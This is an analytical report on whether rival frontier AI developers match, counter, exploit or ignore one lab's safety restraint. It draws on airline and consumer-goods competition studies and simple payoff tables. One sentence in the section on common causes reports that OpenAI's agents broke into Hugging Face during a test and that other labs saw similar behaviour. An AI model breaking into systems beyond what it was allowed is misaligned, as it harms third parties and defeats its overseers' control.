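# Predicting how rival AI developers respond to one lab's safety restraint

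## What the question is and how a response is recognised

Frontier AI developers, also called labs, are the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. In late 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lead a small field. Meta and xAI compete with them in the United States, and Chinese companies are closing the gap with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Each of these companies sometimes has to decide whether to hold back a model because it might do harm. Whether holding back makes anyone safer depends largely on how the others respond.

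Anthropic faced that choice in April 2026, when it decided against a general release of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit unknown security flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives the model's "large increase in capabilities" as the reason and notes that the company's safety policy did not require the decision. The restraint was partial, because Anthropic still gave the model to eleven outside launch partners (including Google, a direct rival) and more than 40 other organisations through *Project Glasswing*, a programme for defending critical software.

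A week later OpenAI released a cybersecurity model for vetted users. A month later, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026), security tests suggested that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was nearly as good as Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting bugs. In June Anthropic itself released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards against hacking, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

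Whether those two months made the world safer depended partly on OpenAI. They gave the defenders on Anthropic's list a head start on fixing flaws, but any equally good model could find the same flaws, so the head start could end once OpenAI had one. Anthropic has used similar reasoning against pausing alone, writing in its safety policy that if one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards, the result could be "a world that is less safe" (quoted by Axios in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

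### The moves and the possible responses

Restraint means a developer's choice to delay, limit or forgo a model, or to bind itself to a safety rule, when doing so weakens its competitive position. It is unilateral when it does not depend on rivals doing the same. A capability jump is a release or result that puts one developer clearly ahead of what its rivals can offer. Mythos Preview involved both, which makes rivals' reactions hard to interpret. A rival that rushes out a hacking tool may be responding to the jump rather than the restraint.

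A rival can respond in four ways.

- Matching is making the same kind of move. OpenAI limited its own cyber model to vetted users a week after Anthropic limited Mythos Preview.
- Countering is answering a rival's gain with a move meant to win back the lost ground. A lab that rushes out a model of equal hacking skill after a competitor's jump is countering.
- Exploiting is answering restraint by speeding up, or by taking the customers, staff or lead that the other lab gives up. A lab that sells a hacking model to the security teams that Anthropic left out is exploiting.
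- Ignoring is carrying on as if the rival had not moved. On August 7, 2026 OpenAI announced that it was slowing work on its next model, Astra. A week later, as Axios reported in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary.

Some acts fit two of these descriptions. OpenAI restricted access to its April model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, but Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that it planned to include thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, compared with the about fifty organisations that Anthropic had picked. OpenAI matched Anthropic's restraint by restricting access, but may also have exploited it by giving access to many more users.

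If rivals match one lab's restraint, the safety benefit extends beyond that lab's own models. If they ignore it, the benefit is limited to the harm that the lab's own model would have done. If they exploit it, they undo some of that benefit, and the result could be worse than no restraint at all if the lab that moves ahead is more careless.

### Why restraint is an odd case for research on rivalry

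Competitive dynamics is the field of management research that studies how firms respond to each other's moves. Its standard account, which Chen (2005) uses in *Competitive Dynamics* to predict responses, is that a firm responds if it is aware of the move, has a motive to respond and is capable of responding. The moves studied are mostly attacks. *Underlying Mechanism behind Word Responses in Competitive Dynamics* (Gao, 2016), a study of 20 consumer electronics makers, defined a competitive action as a market move by which a firm improves or defends its position, such as a price cut, a promotion campaign or market expansion.

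A competitive attack such as a price cut takes customers from a rival, who loses money by not responding. Keeping a model in the laboratory takes nothing from rivals, so they lack the usual motive to respond and have a different one, the chance to gain what the other firm has given up. Restraint is also harder to notice, because everyone sees a launch but outsiders don't know about a halted training run until someone talks about it. The opportunity may also be brief. OpenAI said on August 18, 2026 that its largest planned training run was on hold, and restarted it on August 28. For these reasons, figures on how often firms respond to attacks probably overstate how often they would match an act of restraint.

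How much a lab loses by restraint depends on what the labs compete for. Customers who cannot buy one lab's best model may buy another's. Labs also compete for capital. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing in 2026 to sell shares to the public, and according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), some Anthropic investors wanted its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to tone down his warnings. But restraint can help a lab keep staff. Andrew Freedman, who heads the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued to Axios that OpenAI would have lost even more researchers without its pause. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* describes an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigning over what he saw as a race between Anthropic and OpenAI.

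Much of the disagreement over unilateral restraint is about how valuable it is to be first. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, listed what an early company can gain: customers who find it costly to switch, and first access to scarce hardware, data and talent. They also cited research finding that latecomers often do better, because they can learn from the leader's work and know more about the market. They declined to predict whether moving early or late would be the greater advantage in AI.

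### When one lab's slowing makes another slow

In this example, two labs, A and B, can each slow down or go fast. The numbers below are B's payoffs, in arbitrary units that cover both profit and safety.

| | B slows | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 3 | 2 |
| A goes fast | 0 | 1 |

If A slows, B gets 3 from slowing and 2 from going fast, so it slows too. If A goes fast, B gets 0 from slowing and 1 from going fast, so it goes fast. Economists call such choices strategic complements, meaning that when one firm does more of something, the other wants to do more of it too. In *Multimarket Oligopoly*, Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer classified choices in ordinary markets by whether aggressive play by one firm raises or lowers what its competitors gain from playing aggressively.

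If the 2 becomes a 5, because customers and investors flock to whichever lab is alone in front, B's best reply to a slow A changes from slowing to going fast. A's restraint also makes speed more attractive to B, which gains two points by going fast when A slows but only one when A races. Slowing by A and slowing by B have therefore become strategic substitutes. With only two speeds to choose from, B would go fast whatever A did, but a lab that could choose speeds in between would tend to speed up in response to A's restraint.

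If A's payoffs mirror B's, the version with the 5 is also a collective action problem. Each lab does better by going fast whatever the other does, so both go fast and get 1, though each would get 3 if both slowed down. The people involved can see this and still be unable to act on it alone.

Askell and colleagues named five conditions that make cooperation between AI companies more likely, and four of them correspond to cells of the table. Large shared gains from cooperating raise the 3 that B gets when both labs slow. Limited exposure, meaning that a lab loses little if the other fails to reciprocate, raises the 0 that B gets for slowing while A races. When the advantage from not reciprocating is limited, B gets 2 instead of 5 for racing while A slows. Heavy shared losses when nobody cooperates lower the 1 that B gets when both race, and if the danger of racing pushes that payoff below 0,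 B would slow even if A races.

The remaining condition is trust, which depends on how likely B thinks A is to slow. Suppose the labs choose without seeing each other's choice, and the table has its original 2. B then does better by slowing only if it thinks A is more than 50% likely to slow. If A restrains itself publicly and outsiders can check this, B no longer has that doubt and slows too. This doesn't solve the problem if the 2 is replaced by a 5. Much of the case for moving first therefore rests on the belief that rivals keep going because of mistrust rather than the prize.

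History does not settle which it is. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risk, asked all labs to pause large training runs for six months, and none did. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) attributes this to mistrust, because no lab could be confident that the others would follow. But the labs would also have refused if each stood to gain a lot by racing while the others paused. More than 1,200 lab employees put more weight on competition in a 2026 petition on pacing, meaning deliberately slower capability development. They said "intense competitive pressure" kept any one lab from slowing down, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

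Theory also leaves open whether rivals respond to one lab's restraint with more restraint or less. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race in which their response depends on how the prize is structured. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that competition can lead firms to deploy too early or to wait and learn from a rival's experience.

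### Telling a response from a coincidence

Labs act often, so almost any move comes shortly after another lab's, and timing alone can't show that it was a response. Researchers who study rivalry between firms have the same problem and usually accept it. Gao, following earlier studies, counted a firm's move as a response if it came after a rival's action in the same product market. The data held 2,943 moves over eight years in eight markets, or about one per market every eight days. With thousands of moves, coincidences may average out when researchers compare types of attack. Frontier AI offers only a handful of cases, too few for that, so timing has to be one check among several.

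OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Cyber is a good case to try them on. It appeared on April 14, 2026, seven days after Anthropic's announcement, and the software developer and blogger Willison (2026), in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, called it OpenAI's apparent answer to Mythos. The timing fits that reading, but the product may have come too soon to be a response. Two days after Anthropic's announcement, a source told Axios that OpenAI was "finalizing" a cybersecurity product for a small set of partners (*Scoop*, 2026). Such a product takes longer than two days to build, so OpenAI had probably started work on it before the announcement.

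The company's stated reason is also evidence, but it is weak in both directions. A company may not want to admit that it is following a competitor, or it may blame competitors when it drops a rule it wanted to drop anyway. In the announcement Willison quotes, OpenAI said it was preparing for more capable models of its own over the coming months. But Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI, told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, which was very likely a remark about Anthropic's list.

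It also matters whether the rival had already planned the act. OpenAI launched its identity-check programme for cybersecurity users in February, two months before Mythos Preview, so the idea of restricting access by user was not a reaction to Anthropic. But the new tiers, the thousands of places and the date of the announcement could have been reactions to it.

Finally, the two companies' decisions may have had a shared cause. A likely one is that both labs were at about the same technical level and their models were becoming dangerous in the same way in the same spring, so both restricted access. Overall, the evidence suggests that the scale and presentation of GPT-5.4-Cyber were possibly a response, while the restriction itself was mostly a coincidence.

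Incidents and governments can also be common causes. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the company's August slowdown to two events, neither of which was a rival's move. OpenAI's own agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, and early evidence suggested that Astra might have critical hacking ability. Anthropic and Meta had reported similar behaviour by their models. If either had slowed down that month, it would have seemed to be matching OpenAI, when each lab might only have been reacting to the same kind of incident. Similarly, when Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a White House safety accord on September 29, 2026, an observer could learn almost nothing from the shared signature about how any of them responds to another.

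An act counts as a response if it comes a plausible time after the rival's move, the company's explanation or a visible change of plan connects the two, and no shared cause explains both.

A lab's statements also need to be distinguished from its actions. Gao put announcements of possible future moves in a separate category, with 550 announcements and 2,393 actions, because words are quick, easy and reversible but still commit the speaker to something. AI developers make many such announcements. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that it expected to slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so, months after dropping an earlier commitment to pause on its own. The New York legislator Alex Bores, quoted by Axios, accuses technology companies generally of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. OpenAI's August slowdown was an action, because the company stopped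 reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, on its newest models for two weeks. It reported great cost and delays to its research. A rival's promise to slow down under certain conditions counts only as a statement until the rival stops a training run or changes a release date.

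## Field studies of when firms answer a rival's move

Since the 1980s, researchers in competitive dynamics have studied which moves by one firm draw a response from another. *A review of empirical research on dynamic competitive strategy* (Hutzschenreuter and Israel, 2009) found 137 studies in nine journals between 1986 and 2005 that followed competitive strategy over time. The classic studies of responses use US airlines, a suitable setting because a few carriers compete on the same routes and each can see a rival's new fare as soon as customers can.

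### How researchers turn news into odds

A study of this kind usually starts with news reports. Gao studied consumer electronics makers by searching news archives and the firms' press releases and annual reports. The sample included only firms that ranked in the top five of a market and made at least 5% of its sales, because the theory assumes that rivals are few enough to notice and hurt each other. Frontier AI meets that assumption better than most industries.

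The researcher sorts the moves by firm, date, market and type, then looks for later moves by rivals that could be responses. They also score each move on features that might matter, such as how much attention it attracted, how much of a rival's revenue comes from the affected market, and how hard the move is to copy. They then estimate how those features change the likelihood, number and speed of responses.

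Speed is the hardest of these to model. Hossein Nejad (2014), in *Attention to Competition*, a study of how chief executives notice rivals' moves, used one regression for whether a firm responded and another for how long it took. Only a move that drew a response has a response time, so a regression on response times normally leaves out every move that rivals ignored. Gao used a Cox model instead, a method that medical researchers use to study survival. It has the form

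h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

Here h(t) is the rate at which rivals that have not yet responded do so at time t, and h₀(t) is that rate for a baseline move. The x's are the features of the move, and the b's are weights the researcher estimates from the data. If visibility had a hypothetical weight of 0.7, one extra point of visibility would roughly double the rate of response on any given day, because e^0.7 is about 2. Moves that nobody had answered by the end of the study stay in the data as "no response yet".

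### What made airlines respond

Chen, Smith and Grimm (1992), in *Action Characteristics as Predictors of Competitive Responses*, tested whether the features of an airline's move predicted how many responses it drew and how long those responses took. A move drew more responses when it affected more competitors and when the markets under attack mattered more to them. Strategic moves drew fewer and later responses than tactical ones, and so did moves that took a lot of effort to carry out. Gao lists price cuts, promotions and service improvements as tactical moves, and capacity changes and major product launches as strategic ones. Rivals take longer to understand a strategic move and need more money and staff to answer it.

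By that logic, rivals should respond quickly when a lab cuts its subscription price, because they can change their own prices overnight. They should respond more slowly when a lab launches a much better model, because they may need months to train one as good.

Competitors with a high stake in the market under attack reacted slowly, although Chen, Smith and Grimm had predicted the opposite. This may be because a fight in a firm's most important market can cost more than the firm stands to win back, a possibility Gao raises in discussing later work. A slow reply to a rival's capability jump would therefore be poor evidence that a lab doesn't care.

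Chen and MacMillan (1992), in *Nonresponse and Delayed-Response to Competitive Moves*, used game theory to study why some attacks go unanswered. A defender weighs what it would lose by letting the attack stand against what it would lose in a fight. It loses more by doing nothing when it depends on the market for a large share of its revenue and profit. Retaliation achieves less when the attacker cannot undo its move, because pressure won't make it retreat. In the evidence Gao reviews, firms that rely more on the market under attack are more likely to respond and to match the move, which is consistent with the theory.

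*The role of irreversibilities in competitive interaction* (Chen, Venkataraman and colleagues, 2002) splits the irreversibility of a move into two parts. Internal commitment comes from inertia, as when a company has reorganised itself around a move and would struggle to reverse it. Public commitment comes from publicity. In moves and countermoves between major US airlines, internal commitment made rivals less likely to respond, slower when they did, and less likely to match the move. Public commitment had the opposite effect on all three.

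Chen and Miller (1994), in *Competitive attack, retaliation and performance*, studied how an attacking firm can avoid retaliation. They considered how visible an attack is, how hard it is for rivals to respond in kind, and how central the market is to those rivals. Theories of motivation imply that if an attack is obscure, hard to answer, or aimed at a minor market, rivals will not respond, whatever its other features. Their data did not support this prediction, so it seems that a firm may respond even to an attack with one of these features.

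Responses also depend on which firm moves. Smith and colleagues (1992), as summarised by Gao, found that rivals responded more often to the market leader and copied it more, though not faster. Firms with a history of price cutting drew quick responses and a lot of copying, while firms with a history of strategic moves drew slow responses and little copying. If AI developers behave the same way, restraint by the leading lab is more likely to spread than restraint by a smaller one.

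*Network Effects and Incumbent Response to Entry Threats* (2025) measures airlines' responses to a rival without having to decide which airline's move was a response to which. It uses US data from 1999 to 2022 on routes that Southwest Airlines, a low-cost carrier, entered or threatened to enter. Under a design that Goolsbee and Syverson introduced in 2008, a threat begins when Southwest serves both airports on a route but does not yet fly between them. The analysis compares fares and capacity before and after these events, controlling for fixed differences between routes and for changes that affected every route at once.

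| | Before Southwest's entry | After entry |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in incumbents' fares | 6–8% | 16–18% |
| Increase in incumbents' capacity | 10–40% | 27–46% |

Some of the extra capacity appeared up to six quarters before the threat was in place, so incumbents were responding to a move that had not happened yet. A researcher who pairs each move with later ones would miss that response or mistake it for the initial move. Similarly, an AI lab that expects a rival's launch may bring its own forward, and an observer would then mistake the lab's launch for the initial move and the rival's for the response.

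Incumbents also shifted over the period from cutting fares towards adding flights, even though flights are harder to arrange. A serious enough threat can apparently lead firms to respond even when responding is difficult.

### Awareness, motivation and capability

These findings fit the field's standard account, the awareness-motivation-capability framework, which Chen developed in a 1996 article on competitor analysis. A move's visibility determines whether a rival notices it, the importance of the market determines how motivated the rival is to respond, and the difficulty of responding determines whether it can. *Reflexive and Selective Competitive Behaviors* (Major, Maggitti and colleagues, 2016) treats all three as necessary for a response.

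That sounds like the strict rule that Chen and Miller could not confirm, but the two are compatible if the rule holds only at the extremes. A firm can't respond to a move it has never heard of, but it may well respond to one that got little publicity.

Chen's article also contains a principle of competitive asymmetry. As Hossein Nejad explains it, two rivals will see the same move or relationship differently. A small lab may study every release by the market leader while the leader hardly notices the small lab. The same delay could therefore matter a great deal to one competitor and not at all to another.

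Chen, Su and Tsai tested the framework on airlines in *Competitive tension* (2007). Competitive tension is the strain between a firm and a rival that is likely to lead the firm to act against that rival. The researchers measured it using assessments of each competitor by managers and other people in the industry. The rival's relative size, the volume of its attacks and its capability to contest the firm's position influenced perceived tension, both separately and in combination. Perceived tension makes an attack more likely but is not itself an attack, so the study tests how managers see their rivals more than how firms act.

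The finding on attack volume is encouraging for restraint, because a lab that delays or restricts its models attacks less often. Its rivals should therefore feel less tension and have less reason to rush out a competing release. But a lab that holds back a strong model could still release it. When Anthropic described what Mythos Preview could do and kept it off general sale, it reduced its attack volume but also gave rivals new evidence of its capability. These two effects work against each other, and the framework doesn't predict which is larger.

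Rivals may also react to research before any product exists. Chen, Tribbitt and colleagues (2017), in *Does Rivals' Innovation Matter?*, argue that when a company devotes a lot of its resources to research and development, its competitors anticipate a threat and step up their own product moves. How strongly they respond depends on their size and performance relative to the company, and on how similar their strategies are. A lab that postpones a release but keeps training larger models might therefore still spur its rivals on.

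### Why the commonest response is often none

The airline studies identify what makes a response more or less likely, but the odds may be low to begin with. Steenkamp, Nijs, Hanssens and Dekimpe found in *Competitive Reactions to Advertising and Promotion Attacks* (2005) that, for supermarket goods, the most common reaction to a rival's promotion or advertising was no reaction.

This conflicts with the airline results less than it seems to, because most promotions are small and many do little damage to any one competitor. Ailawadi and colleagues (2001), whose work appears in Hutzschenreuter and Israel's review, studied changes in marketing across 24 categories of US consumer goods between 1990 and 1996. Competitors' responses depended partly on how strongly the change affected their own market share. Chen, Smith and Grimm found a similar pattern among airlines, where attacks on important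 markets drew more responses. Brand managers who ignore most promotions and airlines that defend their main routes could both be basing their decisions on how much a rival's move would hurt them.

The way researchers collect moves also widens the gap. Journalists report what they think is important, so a data set built from news leaves out many small moves that nobody answered. Surveys have a similar bias. Debruyne, Frambach and Moenaert (2006) point out in *Firm Resources* that managers asked to recall a competitor's new product tend to think of a major launch by a key rival. Both kinds of study therefore probably overstate the response rate for the average move. Their rates may be about right for frontier model launches, because those are always prominent.

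Some firms that appear to do nothing reply in words. Smith and Wilson (1995) found that inaction was the most frequent response when the attacker and the defender competed in several markets, but Gao thinks it very possible that they counted verbal replies as inaction. In 1989 McDonald's began testing pizza in some of its restaurants, and Pizza Hut immediately threatened "a war" wherever McDonald's sold it. McDonald's halted the introduction, which Gao attributes to the threat. Restraint can therefore be a response, even to a statement alone. A researcher who recorded only actions would have missed Pizza Hut's reply and seen McDonald's retreat as unprompted.

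Firms also act out of habit. Major and colleagues followed the marketing activity of 58 firms in 11 industries over six years, covering 2,164 firm-rival pairs. A firm's activity partly repeated its earlier level and partly followed its rivals' activity. The strength of these tendencies varied with the firm's past performance, the rival's similarity to the firm and the rival's standing, so managers exercised some choice. To show that a lab exploited a rival's delay, an observer would therefore have to show that the lab moved faster than its usual pace.

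In a study by Debruyne and colleagues, decision-makers with more money, technology and marketing strength felt better able to respond to a rival's new product but were less motivated to do so. The study used Markstrat, a business game in which four to six companies compete in two simulated markets for high-tech consumer goods. Rich companies might be complacent, or they might be right to expect little harm from a newcomer.

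To separate these explanations, Debruyne and colleagues compared decision-makers who paid close attention to competitors with those who did not. Close attention should remove complacency but not a well-founded sense of safety, which it might strengthen by helping a company build up its defences. The loss of motivation faded among the attentive decision-makers, which points to complacency. Frontier labs watch one another closely, so Google's wealth probably does little to reduce its interest in OpenAI's releases.

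### How long a response takes

Smith and Grimm (1991), in *A Communication-Information Model of Competitive Response Timing*, treated a competitor's move as information that another firm must receive and interpret before responding. On this view, firms take longer to respond to moves that are hard to interpret, even if the response itself is easy.

The launch of a new product is the nearest commercial equivalent of a model release. *Response to Competitive Entry* (1998) reports that empirical studies found established firms generally reacted to new products only after a significant delay. Even price cuts came late, although companies can make them quickly, so the time needed to prepare a response can't explain the whole delay.

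Robinson (1988), as cited by Debruyne and colleagues, found that reactions increased with the scale of a competitor's entry up to a point and then declined. Debruyne and colleagues suggest that firms facing a very threatening product may lack the means to respond. The same could be true of a jump in AI capability. Rivals might quickly answer a modest lead with a launch of their own but be unable to answer a very large one for some time.

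The length of "some time" is much harder to estimate. Several studies of reactions to new products, including Bowman and Gatignon's (1995), relied on surveys that asked managers about past launches. Debruyne and colleagues warn that by then the managers know how the product did and how their own company reacted, which affects how serious they remember the threat looking. Hossein Nejad instead used media reports and company documents from a single industry. He found that firms were more likely to respond to moves that stood out in the industry, but found no support for any of his hypotheses about speed. Hutzschenreuter and Israel listed the timing of strategic moves among the areas most in need of further work.

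Predictions of whether a rival will respond are therefore better supported than predictions of when. This is a problem for a lab considering a delay, because much of the benefit depends on timing. The research on airlines and consumer goods gave no basis for predicting that OpenAI would nearly match Mythos Preview's hacking skill within about a month.

### Scoring a delay and a launch

A lab with a finished model could hold it back for three months and tell nobody, hold it back and announce the reason, or sell it as the best model available. The table scores each option on the features from the airline studies. A rival responds in kind to a delay by delaying too.

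| Feature | Effect on rivals' responses | Quiet delay | Public delay | Major launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility | More | None | High | High |
| Threat to rivals' main markets | More, but possibly slower | None | None | High |
| Difficulty of responding in kind | Fewer and later | Low | Low | High |
| Internal commitment | Fewer and later | Low | Low | High |
| Public commitment | More and faster | None | High | High |
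| Predicted response | | Ignoring | Mostly ignoring, with some statements | Countering, after a delay |

Rivals won't respond to the quiet delay because they don't know about it. They may still win customers during the three months, but only with releases they would have made anyway. Secrecy prevents them from deliberately exploiting the delay, but also from matching it.

The launch will almost certainly draw a response because it is public, affects every competitor, and threatens their main source of revenue. Building an equal model takes a long time, so rivals will probably start with quicker moves, such as price cuts or announcements of upcoming products, and release a competing model later.

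The public delay is the difficult case. Rivals know about it and could quickly postpone a release of their own, but the delay does them no harm, and matching it would cost them sales. Threat alone would predict that they carry on as before and perhaps comment, as Anthropic did after OpenAI's August slowdown.

Chen, Venkataraman and colleagues found that publicity made airlines more likely to match a rival's move, which makes the forecast more hopeful for a delay that a lab commits to publicly. It is doubtful that this finding carries over to AI labs. An airline may look weak to its customers and investors if it does not answer a well-publicised attack, whereas a lab does not look weak for ignoring a rival's well-publicised delay. Its sales staff can also use the publicity to identify which customers to call. For publicity to produce matching, someone would have to treat the delay as a standard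 and press other labs to meet it. Employees, governments and customers could all do that, but the airline studies were not designed to measure such pressure.

The forecasts for the quiet delay and the launch would hold under almost any weighting of the five features, but the forecast for the public delay depends on how much publicity matters when there is no threat. Researchers can't estimate that by studying only attacks.

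### What the data leave out

The industries in these studies, which included airlines, consumer electronics, retailers, supermarkets and utilities, were mostly mature. Managers in mature industries can estimate fairly well what a lost customer is worth, so the share of revenue under attack is a reasonable measure of how motivated they are to respond. Frontier AI developers and their investors are also betting on future markets that could be far larger than today's. A lab might therefore respond fiercely to a move that costs it almost no current revenue, or exploit a rival's pause to gain a lead that won't bring in revenue for years.

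A bigger problem is that the data come from articles about events. When a company decides against launching a product, or a competitor considers responding and then doesn't, there is usually no article for a researcher to find. Data sets built this way contain thousands of launches, price cuts and promotions but very few decisions to hold something back, even though those decisions most resemble a lab's restraint.

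Some withdrawals do make the news, such as when an airline drops a profitable route or raises a fare. Its competitors can then follow or take its passengers, which is much like the choice a lab's rivals face when it announces a delay. Researchers could find such cases in the archives they already use to study competitive attacks, and would learn more about restraint from a few hundred of them than from studying fare cuts.

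## Field studies of imitation and mutual forbearance

Firms copy rivals' moves even when those moves do not threaten them. Other labs may therefore copy one lab's public delay, although theories about competitive attacks predict little reaction because the delay does them no harm. Researchers who study imitation try to explain this copying, and a related group studies why firms that could attack each other often hold back.

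### Two reasons to copy a rival

*Why do firms imitate each other?* (Lieberman and Asaba, 2006) divides theories of business imitation into two groups. In information-based theories, a firm copies others because it thinks they know more. In rivalry-based theories, it copies to keep up with competitors or to limit competition with them.

Suppose a lab delays a model after a worrying test. A rival might delay its own model because it now suspects the same danger (information-based imitation), or because it doesn't want governments and business customers to think it the careless one (rivalry-based imitation). These two kinds of imitation lead to different predictions.

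| | Copying for information | Copying to keep position |
|---|---|---|
| Whom firms copy | Large or well-informed firms | Close rivals with similar resources |
| How fast | Slowly at first, then in a rush | As soon as they can |
| Result | Everyone may make the same mistake | Relative positions stay much the same |

The rush and the shared mistake come from an information cascade. Suppose several labs decide one after another whether to release similar models. The models are either all dangerous or all safe, with even odds. Each lab runs a private test that is right 70% of the time. Each lab can also see what earlier labs decided, but not their test results.

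The first lab follows its own test. If the second lab's test disagrees with the first lab's decision, the evidence is balanced, and we assume the second lab follows its own test. If both labs delay, the third can infer that both tests showed danger. Even if its own test shows that the model is safe, the odds are still 7 to 3 in favour of danger, so it delays anyway, as does every lab after it.

Ten delays in a row would then reflect only two test results. If the models are safe, there is a 9% chance (0.3 × 0.3) that the first two tests are both wrong and every lab delays unnecessarily. Likewise, if the models are dangerous, there is a 9% chance that the first two labs release them and all the others follow, whatever their own tests show. A lab that publishes its test results as well as its decision makes both mistakes less likely.

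Managers may also copy rivals to protect themselves. Asaba and Lieberman (1999), in *Why Do Firms Behave Similarly?*, note that managers seldom lose their jobs for a mistake their rivals also made, but take heavy blame for one their rivals avoided. This favours whatever most firms already do, which in frontier AI is usually to release the model.

### What firms copy

Asaba and Lieberman tested the two families against each other with data on 48 Japanese soft-drink makers from 1985 to 1991. They estimated how a firm's chance of launching a product in a given month depended on launches by other firms in the previous six months. They counted launches separately for all other firms, the five largest firms, firms of similar size, and firms from the same original industry, such as brewing or dairy. The count for all firms helped them distinguish copying from a shared reaction to something like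 a change in consumer taste.

When a type of drink was new, firms were more likely to enter after many others had, and especially after the top five firms had. Entry by similar firms had no detectable effect. In established categories such as canned coffee, firms followed others from their own original industry, and the top five had no special influence. This makes sense if firms follow the best-informed company when nobody knows whether a product will sell, and their closest competitors once they know it does.

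Honey drinks are an example of the first pattern. Nisshin Seiyu, a maker of edible oils with a small drinks business, launched one in 1985, and it caught on slowly. After the much better-known Suntory launched its own in 1986, many firms followed, and 28 introduced honey drinks in 1989. Asaba and Lieberman acknowledge that some firms in their data may have launched similar products without copying anyone.

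Firms also copy successful rivals. Haveman (1993) studied 313 American savings and loan associations and found that they tended to follow their best-performing competitors into new markets, according to Bourkha's review (2017).

*Modes of Interorganizational Imitation* (Haunschild and Miner, 1997) distinguished copying a successful firm from copying an act that turned out well. It examined which investment banks companies hired to advise on 539 acquisitions between 1988 and 1993. Companies copied choices that were common, choices made by companies with certain traits, and choices that had led to good results, and each tendency operated independently. Uncertainty strengthened the tendency to copy common choices.

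A good result meant a low premium, the amount a buyer pays above the target's market price. Companies more often hired banks whose earlier clients had paid low premiums, but only when those results were extremely clear. Some still hired banks associated with high premiums, which Haunschild attributed to the banks' fame and success, according to Stanford University's account of the research.

### How a rival reads restraint

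Withholding a frontier model is more like launching a new kind of drink than another canned coffee, because nobody has much experience of what follows. Rivals will therefore probably pay most attention to a lab that seems to know more than they do. They will match its restraint for this reason only if they believe it has found a real danger that their own models may share.

A rival might instead think that the lab is short of computing capacity, or that its model is unreliable and the safety concern is an excuse. The rival then learns nothing about danger and may see a chance to take the lab's customers. If it thinks the delay is marketing meant to make the model sound powerful, it also has no safety reason to follow, though it might copy the marketing.

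Anthropic made its reasons for withholding Mythos Preview fairly easy to check, because outside organisations could test the model. But a lab with a similar model can check those reasons without Anthropic's help, and OpenAI soon had such a model. Anthropic's private knowledge was probably more useful to labs somewhat further behind, which also had the most to gain from using the delay to catch up.

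Rivals also learned from the announcement that such a model was possible and that large organisations wanted it, just as Suntory's rivals learned from its launch about honey drinks. A lab that copies others because of what their actions reveal may therefore copy the product, the restraint or both. Copying both would mean building a hacking model and limiting access to it. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Cyber would be a good example, except that OpenAI probably started work on it before Anthropic's announcement.

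Haunschild and Miner's finding about clear results implies that labs that copy what seems to have worked will mostly copy launches rather than delays. A successful launch brings customers and revenue that everyone can see, but when a delay prevents an accident, nobody can be sure that the accident would have happened. That would change if a visible accident at a less careful lab made the value of waiting clear.

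Restraint could still spread through labs copying each other to keep their position, even among labs that doubt the danger. This would happen only if governments, customers or employees rewarded the lab that holds back, so that its closest rivals lost standing by comparison. Those rivals would probably take the least demanding step that protects their reputation, such as publishing a policy, before they stopped a training run. The spread of written safety frameworks may be partly this kind of imitation.

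### Holding back for fear of retaliation

Northwest Airlines once cut fares on night flights with empty seats from Minneapolis and other Midwestern cities to the West Coast. Continental Airlines quickly responded by cutting fares in markets important to Northwest. A Northwest manager then told his pricing analysts to live by "the Golden Rule". He later testified that this meant not starting price cuts in another carrier's market, for fear of how that carrier might retaliate.

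Firms that compete in several of the same markets sometimes hold back from attacking each other. Researchers call this restraint mutual forbearance, and they call the overlap that makes it possible multimarket contact. Bernheim and Whinston (1990) worked out when this contact helps firms hold back in *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior*. When firms compete for years, each compares what it would gain now by undercutting a rival with what it would lose later from retaliation.

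Suppose two airlines meet on two routes, with these payoffs for each.

| | Gain from undercutting | Later loss from retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| Route 1 | 10 | 15 |
| Route 2 | 10 | 8 |
| Both routes | 20 | 23 |

If each airline retaliates only on the route where it was attacked, both hold back on route 1 and fight on route 2. If an attack on either route brings retaliation on both, an airline that attacks at all might as well attack on both. It would then gain 20 and lose 23, because its net loss on route 1 would exceed its net gain on route 2, so it holds back on both.

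Linking the routes works because they differ. If both were like route 2, an airline that attacked on both would gain 20 and lose 16, so it would still attack. Contact across markets helps when firms have more to lose in some markets than in others.

*Living by the "Golden Rule"* (Evans and Kessides, 1994) tested for mutual forbearance on the 1,000 largest domestic airline routes in the United States. Fares were higher on routes where the competing airlines also met on many other routes. Ciliberto and Williams, in *Does Multimarket Contact Facilitate Tacit Collusion?*, calculated that fares were about 5% higher on a route at the 75th percentile of contact than on one at the 25th. They found a difference of 3% when they repeated the analysis with data from 2006 to 2008.

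Those figures could be misleading, because airlines choose their routes and may meet most often where fares are high anyway. To deal with this, Ciliberto and Williams used data on airport gates. Airlines lease gates for years at a time, so their gates influence which routes they serve but can't change quickly when demand does. With the gate data, the estimated effect rose to between 6.5% and 8.5%. A simpler estimate without the gate data, covering every route with at least two airlines, was under 1%. The direction of the effect is therefore better supported than its size.

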